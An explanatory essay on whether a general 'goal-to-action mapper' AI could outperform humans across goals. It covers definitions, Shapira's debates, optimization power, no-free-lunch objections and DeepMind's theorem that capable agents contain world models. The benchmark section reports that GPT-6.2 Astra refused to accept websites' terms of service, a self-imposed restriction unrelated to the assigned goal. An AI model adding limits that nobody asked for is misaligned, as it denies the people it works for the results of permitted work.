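# Could a general goal-to-action mapper outperform humans, and how far away is one?

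## What a goal-to-action mapper is

A goal-to-action mapper is a system that takes in a goal and outputs actions meant to achieve it. The phrase comes from debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where it refers to a single system that could find a way to achieve any goal, in any field, that anyone gave it. Some people expect AI to become such a system. People have this ability to a degree. A capable adult who is asked to plan a wedding, learn to weld or win a seat on the town council will usually make some headway. Whether one machine could do better than people across a wide range of such goals, and how far present AI is from doing so, both depend on what exactly the term covers.

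### One goal, followed through

Suppose the goal is "get this small shop to break even by June". The system takes in that sentence and whatever it can find out about the shop, such as the bank balance, the stock list, last week's sales and emails from suppliers. It then outputs an action, for example ordering forty candles. Two weeks later, six candles have sold. The system takes in that result along with the same goal and outputs its next action, perhaps lowering the price. This repeats until June, when the accounts show whether the shop broke even.

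The candle example is invented, but it describes a real arrangement. In spring 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Blooloop reported that it also chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that it dealt with suppliers too. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

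A *goal* ranks outcomes from better to worse. It can be precise, like "break even by June", or too vague to rank most outcomes, like "run a nice shop". An *action* is anything the system does that can change something outside it, such as paying an invoice or asking a supplier a question. The *environment* is everything the system acts on and observes, which for the shop means the street, the staff, the customers and the bank. A *policy* is the rule that determines the next action from everything the system has observed so far. The rule doesn't have to be written down, so a shopkeeper's habits count as a policy. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes the goal as an input, so that a different goal leads to different actions in the same circumstances. This is the formal version of a mapper. An *AI agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools (a browser, an email account, a payment card),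 so that it acts, observes the result and acts again.

The loop can go wrong. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed the company's account of its early days. The agent in charge ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, the agent suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, the agent ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones to use in fresh sandwiches. The agent got feedback at each step but lacked a good *world model*, meaning information that predicts what will follow from each action in each situation.

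Fortune (2026) describes each Andon operation as a lead agent, in the role of chief executive, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. A comparison with people should therefore cover the whole system, including all its agents, tools and money, because a language model by itself only produces text and can't buy anything. Andon's agents also employ people for the physical work, and it was the staff who knew about the eggs. If the café broke even, the staff might deserve part of the credit, so it takes some care to decide what counts as part of the system.

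### Any goal as input

In 2023 Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI could well kill everyone, defined a fully general goal-to-action mapper as *goal-complete*: an AI that accepts any goal and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Shapira modelled the term on Turing-completeness. The circuits of an early video game could play only that game, whereas a Turing-complete computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Similarly, a goal-complete AI could take over any other AI's goal and pursue it. The definition does not depend on Shapira's further argument that AI will converge on this design, as electronics converged on general-purpose chips.

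Readers questioned Shapira's use of "effectively" and "arbitrary". One asked whether a machine that tries random actions forever would qualify, since it must eventually reach the goal. Shapira agreed that very slow or very weak steering is a degenerate case, so "effectively" has to include some standard of performance. "Arbitrary" also needs a limit. Most goals that could in principle be written down specify a position for every atom in the universe, and the same reader objected that, across all such goals, a person trying hard does no better than a machine acting at random. A usable claim has to be about a wide range of goals that people might plausibly have, with some stated weight on each.

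The phrase "goal-to-action mapping" comes from Shapira's 2023 debates. It is a chapter title in *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power?* (2025), a debate with the financial-data entrepreneur Alexander Campbell recorded that August. Two months later Shapira debated Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in AI at Oregon State University. That debate, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, presents the idea as a search problem: given a goal, find actions likely to yield it "when you play causality forward". Pope objected that this was underspecified. In Pope's view a system's abilities stay close to the data it learned from, so a description that includes neither data nor mechanism is of very little help in understanding any system engineers might build.

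The objection is fair, but it matters more for predicting whether present methods will lead to a goal-complete system than for measuring a system. The definition covers only inputs and outputs, which is enough for a tester to set goals and record the results without knowing how the system works inside. It is not enough for the prediction, which depends on how far learning can generalize beyond the training data. Shapira and Pope never agreed on that.

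The definition excludes Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue found excellent moves, but it was a *narrow* system, built to win at chess and unable to take on another goal, such as running a shop. A beaver is excluded because it has its own aims and no one can assign it new ones. An AI could in principle be like the beaver in this respect and still be far more resourceful than any person. It would not be a mapper in the sense used here, because its goal would not be an input.

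People disagree about how separate abilities and goals are in real AI systems. In a 2026 debate with the exercise scientist Mike Israetel, Shapira compared an AI to a car. The engine is a general capacity to find paths to objectives and has no destination built in, while the steering picks the objective. On this view, the part of ChatGPT that refuses certain requests is a small module attached to the steering. Israetel replied that ChatGPT can explain why it refuses, and that a highly intelligent system would review a plainly stupid goal and drop it. The two largely agreed on how capable AI would be by 2040 but disagreed about what would determine its goals. Current agents fall somewhere between the two views, since they accept an enormous variety of goals in plain language but also have dispositions from training that no user asked for.

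### Scores, baselines and optimization power

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure how well a system does at a goal. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 over five runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged about $11,200.

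Real customers have been harder to win. In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In the set-up described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three newer models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to create sub-agents. No human could help. After 77 hours all fifteen businesses had lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It had spent little on advertising and had refused to accept websites' terms of service, a restriction unrelated to making a profit. On Andon Labs' figures, Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made eleven sales between them and lost about $203 each, while those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost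 about $256 each. Leaving the money in the bank would have beaten all three. But 77 hours is a very short time for a business, so the losses are weak evidence of how the same agents would do over a year.

The ranking only compares the models with one another. Comparing them with people would require a *human baseline*, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks, with specified time and tools. Here, that would mean measuring how a group of people did with $1,000 per business, the same accounts and the same 77 hours. Most of them might lose money too, which would make a loss of $89 look less bad.

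Profit is a score for one kind of goal. *Optimization power* is an attempt at a quantity that would apply to all of them. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Shapira names as the biggest single influence on these views. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the goal. Take the outcome that the system actually reached, and find the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good. The smaller the share, the smaller the target the system hit. The measure, in bits, is

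optimization power = log₂ (1 / share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose that if nobody steers, the shop's accounts could be in any of 1,024 equally likely states in June, and that 32 of those are at least as good as the state the system brought about. The share is 1/32, so the optimization power is 5 bits. Reaching the single best state would take 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million outcome corresponds to about 20 bits.

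The formula needs a measure of what would happen without the system, which is hard to choose for a shop. An agent that loses $89 may have steered quite well compared with random spending, but it did worse than keeping the shop closed and the money in the bank. Readers of the original post objected that wealth also lets people reach unlikely outcomes, so a rich owner who props up a failing shop would score highly. They also noted that the score ignores how many attempts the system needed. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate it exactly for the vast majority of real problems and offers it as a standard to aim at. Yudkowsky proposes defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a large number of bits in one field is not enough. This requirement for breadth distinguishes a mapper from Deep Blue.

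### Whether it could be done, and how far off it is

The evidence on whether a goal-to-action mapper could outperform people across a wide range of goals consists largely of arguments about physics, computation and what human brains can already do. Estimating how far present systems are from such a mapper requires measurements of AI systems and people on the same goals, and a scale for measuring the gap between them.

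Agreeing that a goal-to-action mapper is possible doesn't establish when one could be built. Near the end of their debate, Shapira asked Pope whether, among all possible algorithms, one exists that takes a goal and returns actions good enough to outmaneuver the human race. Pope answered, "Obviously it does", but said that currently available techniques offered no way to create it. Shapira said that some configuration of the bits on a data center's drives would be a massively superintelligent mapper, but agreed that nobody knew how to find it and that we may never do so.

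Someone who accepts all of that can still expect the mapper next year, next century or never. Predicting a date requires further premises about which methods lead there, how fast they are improving and what might stop them. Shapira expects robustly superhuman AI within about a decade of the 2026 debate, but extrapolates that estimate from current trends rather than deriving it from the algorithm's existence.

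In late 2026, AI agents finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their performance is uneven across kinds of work. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the AI store manager Luna could recruit a shop's staff, but had to be reminded of the policy it had written before it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forecast a profit within three months, but the shop had not made one by September, when the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as having no customers and losing money fast.

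## Stating precisely what it means to act well across goals

To compare an AI with people across goals, a tester has to write the goals down, score performance on each one and combine the scores. Researchers have a fairly standard way of doing the first two. Most of the disagreement is about how to combine the scores, because either the AI or the people can come out ahead on the same results, depending on how much each goal counts.

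### Goals as states to reach

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the goal-conditioned policy exactly. In its model, the world has a finite number of *states*, such as "machine jammed, robot beside it", and the agent always sees which state it is in. At each step it takes one of a finite number of actions. A *transition probability* is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, such as the chance that pressing reset on a jammed machine gets it running.

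The simplest goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Such goals can be sub-goals in a sequence with a fixed order, and a larger goal can allow a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal, written n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. It can repair the machine, which takes a fixed sequence of actions that must each have the right result, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. A repair with twelve steps has depth 12. Reporting has depth 1, because the robot only has to reach an engineer at some point and report the fault there. The whole goal, "repair it or report it", therefore has depth 12, and the robot succeeds if it does either.

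The score compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same world. An agent has *failure rate* δ (delta) up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

Suppose the robot has time for only one of its two options. If each step of a three-step repair works 90% of the time (the numbers here are made up), the repair succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The search for an engineer succeeds with probability 0.8, so the best possible agent looks for an engineer. A robot that always attempts the repair succeeds 91% as often as the best agent, so its failure rate on this goal is about 0.09. This rate doesn't count the 20% of cases in which even the best agent would fail against the robot.

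People also have a failure rate, δ. On any single goal, the best possible success rate is the same for an AI and a person, so whichever succeeds more often has the lower δ. This maximum matters when comparing results on different goals. A success rate of 0.4 where the maximum is 0.5 gives a δ of 0.2, which is better than the δ of 0.3 from a success rate of 0.7 on a goal that a perfect agent would always achieve. Nobody knows the maximum for a real shop, so in practice testers report raw success or profit.

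This definition is narrower than the everyday idea of a goal. A goal here is either met or missed, so "make as much profit as possible" has to become something like "finish with at least $10,000". Deadlines also fit badly. "Break even by June" only makes sense if the state includes the date, but the set-up requires every state to be reachable from every other, and May can't be reached from June.

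### Legg and Hutter's single score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way of combining scores in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), three years before Legg co-founded DeepMind. Their measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

An *environment* μ is a program that takes in the agent's actions and gives out observations and rewards. The sum covers every such program that a computer could in principle run and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, and simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

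The framework expresses goals as rewards, so "win at chess" and "lose at chess" are two environments with the same rules and opposite rewards. An agent in this framework usually has to infer its goal from the rewards, whereas a goal-to-action mapper gets the goal as an input. Apart from this difference, the formula is suitable for defining general ability, since it specifies a set of goals and a weight for each.

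Nobody can calculate it, though. To establish K(μ), one would have to show that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time before producing anything, others never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which is which. A researcher who finds a program that produces the environment has an upper limit for K(μ), but in general can't confirm that the program is the shortest.

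The weights also depend on the language in which the programs are written, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the *reference machine*. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. That length is fixed but can be large, and each bit of change in K doubles or halves a weight. Suppose that a chess environment takes 10 bits and a shopkeeping environment 20 in one language, while chess takes 20 and shopkeeping 10 in another. (Real environments would take far more.) Chess then counts 1,024 times as much as shopkeeping in the first language and 1/1,024 as much in the second. A superb chess player who is bad at business would outscore a good shopkeeper in the first language and score lower in the second.

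Even with an agreed language, the formula would give very little weight to most of what people want. A wedding, for example, involves a town, a caterer and two families, and any program that reproduces them will be far longer than one for an abstract puzzle.

### The no-free-lunch objection

The opposite approach would be to weight all goals equally. The objection from Shapira's reader applies here, that across all possible goals a person trying hard does no better than chance. It rests on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Their paper *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* summarizes the result that any two algorithms are equivalent when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. The reader treated each possible goal as one of those problems.

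A search through three boxes shows why. One box contains a prize, and a searcher opens boxes until the prize turns up. If the prize is equally likely to be in each box, the searcher is equally likely to need one, two or three looks, for an average of two. This average is the same whatever order the searcher follows, so no searcher does better on average than any other.

Now suppose the chances are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Opening the likeliest box first takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4 looks on average. The reverse order takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.6. The boxes are the same, but now knowing something about where prizes tend to be can reduce the average number of looks.

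People who reply to the objection all argue that real goals resemble the second case. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes someone who rolls a die to fill in a table of inputs and outputs, then reveals the entries one at a time. Knowing one entry doesn't help anyone guess the next. Byrnes argues that the theorem applies to that kind of table, not to making and carrying out plans in the real world. Yudkowsky similarly argues in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* that people live in a universe far more orderly than one with its atoms placed at random. Human intelligence works in this universe, and an argument that ruled out general machine intelligence on these grounds would also rule out the human brain, since it is a physical system facing the same goals.

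Shapira replied that the reader was holding goal-completeness to a standard that nobody applies to computers. It is still useful to call computers universal, even though most possible programs would output strings of near-random digits too long for any computer on Earth to ever print. Shapira uses the term to distinguish a large cluster of agents that can steer towards a very broad range of goals, such as humans, from another cluster that can't, such as other animals and narrow AI.

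This reply has a mathematical version. *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, a paper on search algorithms, proves that the theorem fails when a problem's weight depends on the length of its description, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Some algorithms are then better than others on average.

But these replies only support the idea of acting well across the goals that people have, or the goals that our universe makes achievable, not across all goals. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, also points out that the theorems extend beyond the case where all possibilities are equally likely. Loosely speaking, as many sets of weights favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the other way round. In the box example, the order that takes 1.4 looks on average when the chances are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 takes 2.6 when they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. So anyone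 who claims that one system is better than another has to say which goals count and how much, not just that the goals have some structure.

### How the weights decide the winner

With a stated goal distribution, the claim that an AI outperforms people on average becomes

Σ w(g) × [success rate of the AI on g − success rate of the people on g] > 0

where the sum runs over the goals g, and the weights w(g) add up to 1. The table shows made-up success rates on three kinds of goal, which could be writing software, answering research questions and running a shop.

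| | Software | Research questions | Shop | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Humans | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The AI wins with equal weights, and the humans win when the shop has a weight of 0.6. If the other two kinds share the remaining weight equally, the two sides tie when the shop's weight is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the humans win above that. Two people could agree about every number in the first three columns and still disagree about which side is better overall, and more testing wouldn't settle it because they disagree about how much each kind matters.

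"Better on average" is also a different claim from "better on most goals". In the table, the AI is better on two of the three kinds of goal. But an AI that scored 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 where people scored 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 would have the higher average, 0.67 to 0.47, and still do worse on two of the three. Counting goals also involves weights, because the result depends on how the tester divides goals into kinds. If the tester split "running a shop" into buying, selling and managing staff, and the AI in the table did worse than people at all three, it would go from being better on two kinds out of three to two out of five.

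The claim that a system is better on every goal doesn't require weighting the goals, because a system that is ahead on all of them is ahead on any weighted average. But it is far harder to establish than a claim about an average, since a single exception refutes it and no finite number of tests can rule out an exception among untried goals. People who say that AI will outperform humans "at everything" are usually making the claim about every goal, but their evidence is nearly always an average over a chosen set of tasks.

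The question of whether a mapper could outperform people across a wide range of goals lies between these extremes. It is best read as a question about average performance over a stated range of goals with stated weights, and the answer should include where the system does worse than people. In real tests, whoever chooses the tasks and the people for comparison also sets the weights, often without saying so.

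### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent fails rarely enough on sufficiently deep goals, its policy contains an accurate model of the transition probabilities of its world, whatever the agent is made of and however it learned. This result qualifies Pope's complaint about goal-to-action mapping, which was that a description of inputs and outputs reveals very little about a system's insides.

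The idea of the proof is to give the agent either-or goals and see which half it chooses. Take the reset button on the jammed machine, and suppose that pressing it gets the machine running with probability P. A tester wants to find P without touching the machine, using only the robot's choices. (The robot and its button are an illustration, but the steps are those of the proof.) The tester gives the robot this goal:

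- either turn left now, then press reset on the jammed machine 25 times in all, with at most k successes
- or turn right now, then press reset on the jammed machine 25 times in all, with more than k successes

The first turn commits the robot to one half. After that, it can't change the odds, because every press works with probability P. The best possible agent therefore turns left if "at most k" is the more likely result and right if "more than k" is.

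The tester asks again with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The robot turns right when k is low and left when k is high enough. It switches near the median number of successes, which is close to 25 × P, so dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of P.

An imperfect robot can switch in the wrong place, but not by much. Suppose P is 0.5 and the robot's failure rate is 0.2, so its chance of success must always be at least 80% of the best available. At k = 11, "more than 11" has a probability of about 0.65 and "at most 11" about 0.35. Since 0.35 is less than 80% of 0.65, the robot has to turn right. At k = 13 the probabilities are reversed, so it has to turn left. It can turn either way only at k = 12, where both probabilities are 0.5. The switch therefore comes at 12 or 13, and the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

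Each press uses up two sub-goals, one for reaching the jammed machine and pressing the button and one for the result. With the first turn added, 25 presses make a goal of depth 51, and 100 presses make a goal of depth 201. For any transition probability P, the theorem guarantees that

error of the estimate ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the bound is √(0.5 / 40), or about 0.11, at n = 51. At n = 201 it is √(0.5 / 160), or about 0.056, so roughly quadrupling the number of presses halves the bound. The bound is loose in this example, since the robot's choices at depth 51 gave P to within 0.02, but it has to hold for every combination of P, n and δ.

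The tester used only the robot's choices, so the information about P must already be in whatever produces them. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the tester could reconstruct the whole world model. The theorem therefore establishes that training an agent to pursue long goals reliably is at least as hard as learning how its world works. If part of the world is too unpredictable or too poorly documented for anyone to learn, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long goals that depend on it. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the world model to plan, or that the model is stored in any recognizable form.

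Pope doubted that current methods produce abilities far beyond the training data. The theorem does not settle this, because it establishes what information a mapper needs but not how a system could get it.

### Rare events and short-sighted agents

An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without knowing how likely a rare event is. When P is 0.01 and δ is 0.2, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.022, more than twice the probability itself. In 25 presses, an event with a 1% chance never happens 78% of the time. A robot that treated the event as impossible would always choose "at most k", and it would be right for every k, so it would make the same choices as a robot that knew the correct probability.

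Longer goals can test whether an agent has learned about rarer events. Over 100 presses, the event happens at least once 63% of the time, so at k = 0 a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 has to choose "more than 0". The robot that treats the event as impossible chooses wrongly and fails the test. But for any fixed depth and any failure rate above zero, some events are so improbable that an agent can do well without having learned about them. This should worry anyone who judges a system by its average success, because a shop agent, for example, could do well on most goals of moderate depth without knowing how likely a fire is.

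A *myopic* agent, which pursues only next-step goals, needs even less. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all goals of the form "be in one of these states after your next action" while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. It only has to identify the best action. Suppose two buttons each open a door with the same probability. Pressing either one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the agent's choice gives no information about the probability. A high score on one-step tasks is therefore poor evidence of a world model, and the theorem becomes informative only when goals have several steps.

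### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can always return to a state it has left. These assumptions fail for a shopkeeper, who doesn't know what customers are willing to pay, can face a new competitor across the street, and may never recover from bankruptcy. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't randomize, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.

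*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees everything and that it doesn't randomize. Randomized agents must still contain a world model if their failure rate is below 0.5. The proof needs this limit because an agent that knows nothing can choose between the halves of an either-or goal by tossing a coin, and it will always get at least half of the best available chance of success.

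The extension to hidden information requires goals to refer to the true state of the world, even if the agent can't see that state. The agent may therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds. For example, an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. Cifuentes also notes that the best agent in this proof wanders at random after its first choice, which works because there is no deadline, and that rewarding speed might make the theorem false. Real goals nearly always have some kind of deadline, so the case with hidden information is still unsettled for them.

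Cifuentes still assumes that the world doesn't change. An agent that must cope with change probably needs to know more. Richens and Tom Everitt, another of the DeepMind authors, showed in earlier work that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its world. For example, someone may predict umbrellas and wet streets well just by knowing that they go together. But once the council starts washing the streets on sunny days, predicting umbrellas requires knowing whether wet streets cause people to carry them.

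### Uneven competence

The strongest assumption is that the failure rate holds for every goal up to depth n. Today's AI agents are far from meeting this, since they can complete a day's worth of skilled programming but also order eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities well. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50. Because these agents had an explicit world model and planned with it, the experiment shows that a tester can extract a model from the choices of an agent that fails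 at some goals, but it is not evidence that agents built without a model develop one.

An average is also enough in theory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the failure rate on every goal with an average over a specified family of either-or goals, and allows agents that randomize. If one half of a goal would succeed 75% of the time and the other half 25%, an agent that gets 90% of the best possible result can choose the worse half at most 15% of the time. To do well on average on such lopsided choices, an agent therefore has to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. When the odds are nearly even, a wrong choice hardly lowers the agent's success rate, so it reveals almost nothing about whether the agent can tell them apart. Averaged over all transitions, the error in the recovered model is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as goals get deeper and a term proportional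 to the agent's average shortfall.

As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. The weights on goals therefore determine both who wins a comparison and how much can be inferred from a good score about the agent's knowledge. A high average over a narrow set of goals guarantees only that the agent knows a narrow part of the world.

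Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in *World Models in Pieces* and argue that uniform competence is unattainable. They consider an agent that chooses each action from the current state and the goal, without using memory, and that falls short of the best possible on at least one goal. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on some deeper goal. The proof repeats the goal on which the agent falls short. For example, if the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on a task, and the goal is to do that task seven times in a row, returning to the start each time, it achieves at most 0.9^7, or 48%, of the best possible rate.

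This means that no imperfect agent of this type can have a failure rate of 0.2 on all goals, however long. That is consistent with the original theorem, which concerns goals up to some fixed depth. The proof doesn't cover agents that learn from their first few attempts, as people often do.

In place of one failure rate for everything, Lu and colleagues certify an agent one transition at a time. For each transition they construct either-or goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent's choices pass the test, then with n attempts at the transition and a failure rate δ below 0.5,

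error of the estimate ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks quickly as the number of attempts grows, but the second stays constant. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.05 from the original formula at the same depth. With δ = 0.2, it is about 0.09, which is worse than the original 0.056. The newer result is an improvement for parts of the world that an agent has nearly mastered, but it is less useful where the agent is only decent.

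The test also requires the tester to know the true transition probability, or have a good estimate of it, before issuing a certificate. A simulator can supply the true probabilities for a maze, but someone would first have to measure them for a shop. Lu and colleagues knew them for a maze with 625 cells, where they put a key and a door at places where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper at places where it had failed. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door. When it was sent to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck going in circles.

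## Judging whether one system could outperform humans across goals

The case that one system could do better than people across a wide range of goals has four premises:

1. People show that a single mind can pursue very different goals.
2. Birth, energy and speed limited the human brain in ways that don't limit machines.
3. Machines already do better than people at many individual goals.
4. One system can combine those abilities.

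If all four hold, a goal-to-action mapper that outperforms people on a weighted average of goals is possible. Critics mostly dispute where human versatility comes from, how far anything could outperform people at goals that involve luck or other people, and whether the abilities have to belong to one system.

### How general people are

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people with falcons and sperm whales. A falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour but would drown in the sea, and a whale can dive miles deep but can't fly. People have outdone both with machines, although nothing in our ancestors' lives selected for either skill. The page treats generality as a matter of degree and suggests judging it by how much a mind can learn, not how much it knows. For example,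 Alice memorizes the route to each shop in a new town, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere in town.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that human intelligence is itself highly specialized. He gives vision as one example. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a yes-or-no judgment about what someone sees is a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. Three fibres have 8 patterns, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns and 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, of which a brain can learn only a tiny fraction. If a surgeon shuffled the fibres at random, the signals would carry the same information, but the patient would find it extremely hard to learn to see again, because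 the brain relies on neighbouring fibres coming from neighbouring points in the scene.

The arithmetic is right, but like the no-free-lunch objection, it applies to machines as much as to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in 2025 that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun himself expects machines to eventually surpass people in every field where people are capable. If evolution specialized the brain for seeing, walking and dealing with other people, a machine probably has the most room to do better on goals unlike these, such as chess.

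### Minds and culture

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that individual minds explain human success. In a 2024 debate, which Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis* reproduces in part, Hanson called culture "humanity's superpower". People had large brains for half a million years, and Hanson thinks their ability to watch others, work out what was worth copying and copy it successfully set them apart. Innovations then accumulated over generations. Economic growth comes from inventing things and spreading them, and Hanson thinks spreading them usually matters more.

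AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records Hanson's view that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none fully general, and that it will improve as industry does, through lots of little things. If so, there may be no single general ability for engineers to increase. When Shapira described optimization power as a quantity that could increase very quickly, Hanson asked why it wasn't just a summary of our overall capacities. Levy, in *The Earthling’s Secret Weapon*, likewise credits human success to culture that builds up over generations, and concludes that explosive growth in machine intelligence is less of a threat than many people think.

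Shapira replied that culture amounts to several brains passing notes, and that each new idea still has to arise in one of them. For example, one person, Einstein, worked out both special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915, two of the largest advances in physics. Shapira's other example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which started from the rules of chess, without any human games, and came to play better than any person. Yet in 1970 someone could plausibly have argued that people play chess well because they have a chess culture, with books of openings and records of past games.

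Both examples leave out conditions that the success depended on. Einstein built on Maxwell's equations and on geometry developed by nineteenth-century mathematicians, so someone with an equally good brain 20,000 years ago would not have discovered relativity. AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and could play tens of millions of games against itself, each with a clear result. A system learning to run a shop could not practice by opening the same shop that many times.

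Hanson's account also has gaps. It explains how innovations spread through copying, but not how anyone came up with them. Hanson thought that a brain a quarter of the size might have been enough for culture, so Shapira asked why human brains had kept growing. Hanson replied that one reason was the large returns from "more clever analysis" of social situations. Shapira responded that clever analysis can also improve a tool, so it looks a lot like the general ability that Hanson doubted.

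If people owe their success to culture, a system that absorbs and shares it faster than they do could outperform them without any special general faculty. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they start with much of the accumulated culture that Hanson emphasizes. Shapira adds that an AI could spread a discovery to all its parts in under a millisecond. Hanson also accepted that there is enormous headroom above present human capacities, but doubted that one machine could race far ahead of the rest of the world economy.

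Hanson's view affects whom an AI must beat to outperform humans. He regards corporations as already superintelligent compared with any one person, since a company can analyse products and marketing far better than a customer can. Shapira called them only mildly superintelligent, because they depend on their employees' brains. Either way, an AI that designs cars better than any individual might still do worse than Toyota.

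### Room above the human brain

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. Shapira argues that human heads grew until childbirth became dangerous, which suggests that even larger brains would have been useful. Some anthropologists think the mother's energy supply limits brain size, rather than the width of her pelvis, but neither limit applies to a data center.

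It is much less clear how much a larger brain would add. Elephants and sperm whales have bigger brains than people do, so Shapira relies on the *encephalization quotient*, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. People have by far the highest value, but we can't tell from that how well a much larger human brain would work. Hanson agreed that a brain eight times the size would have more capacity, but didn't know how much more, and thought there were more promising ways to improve people.

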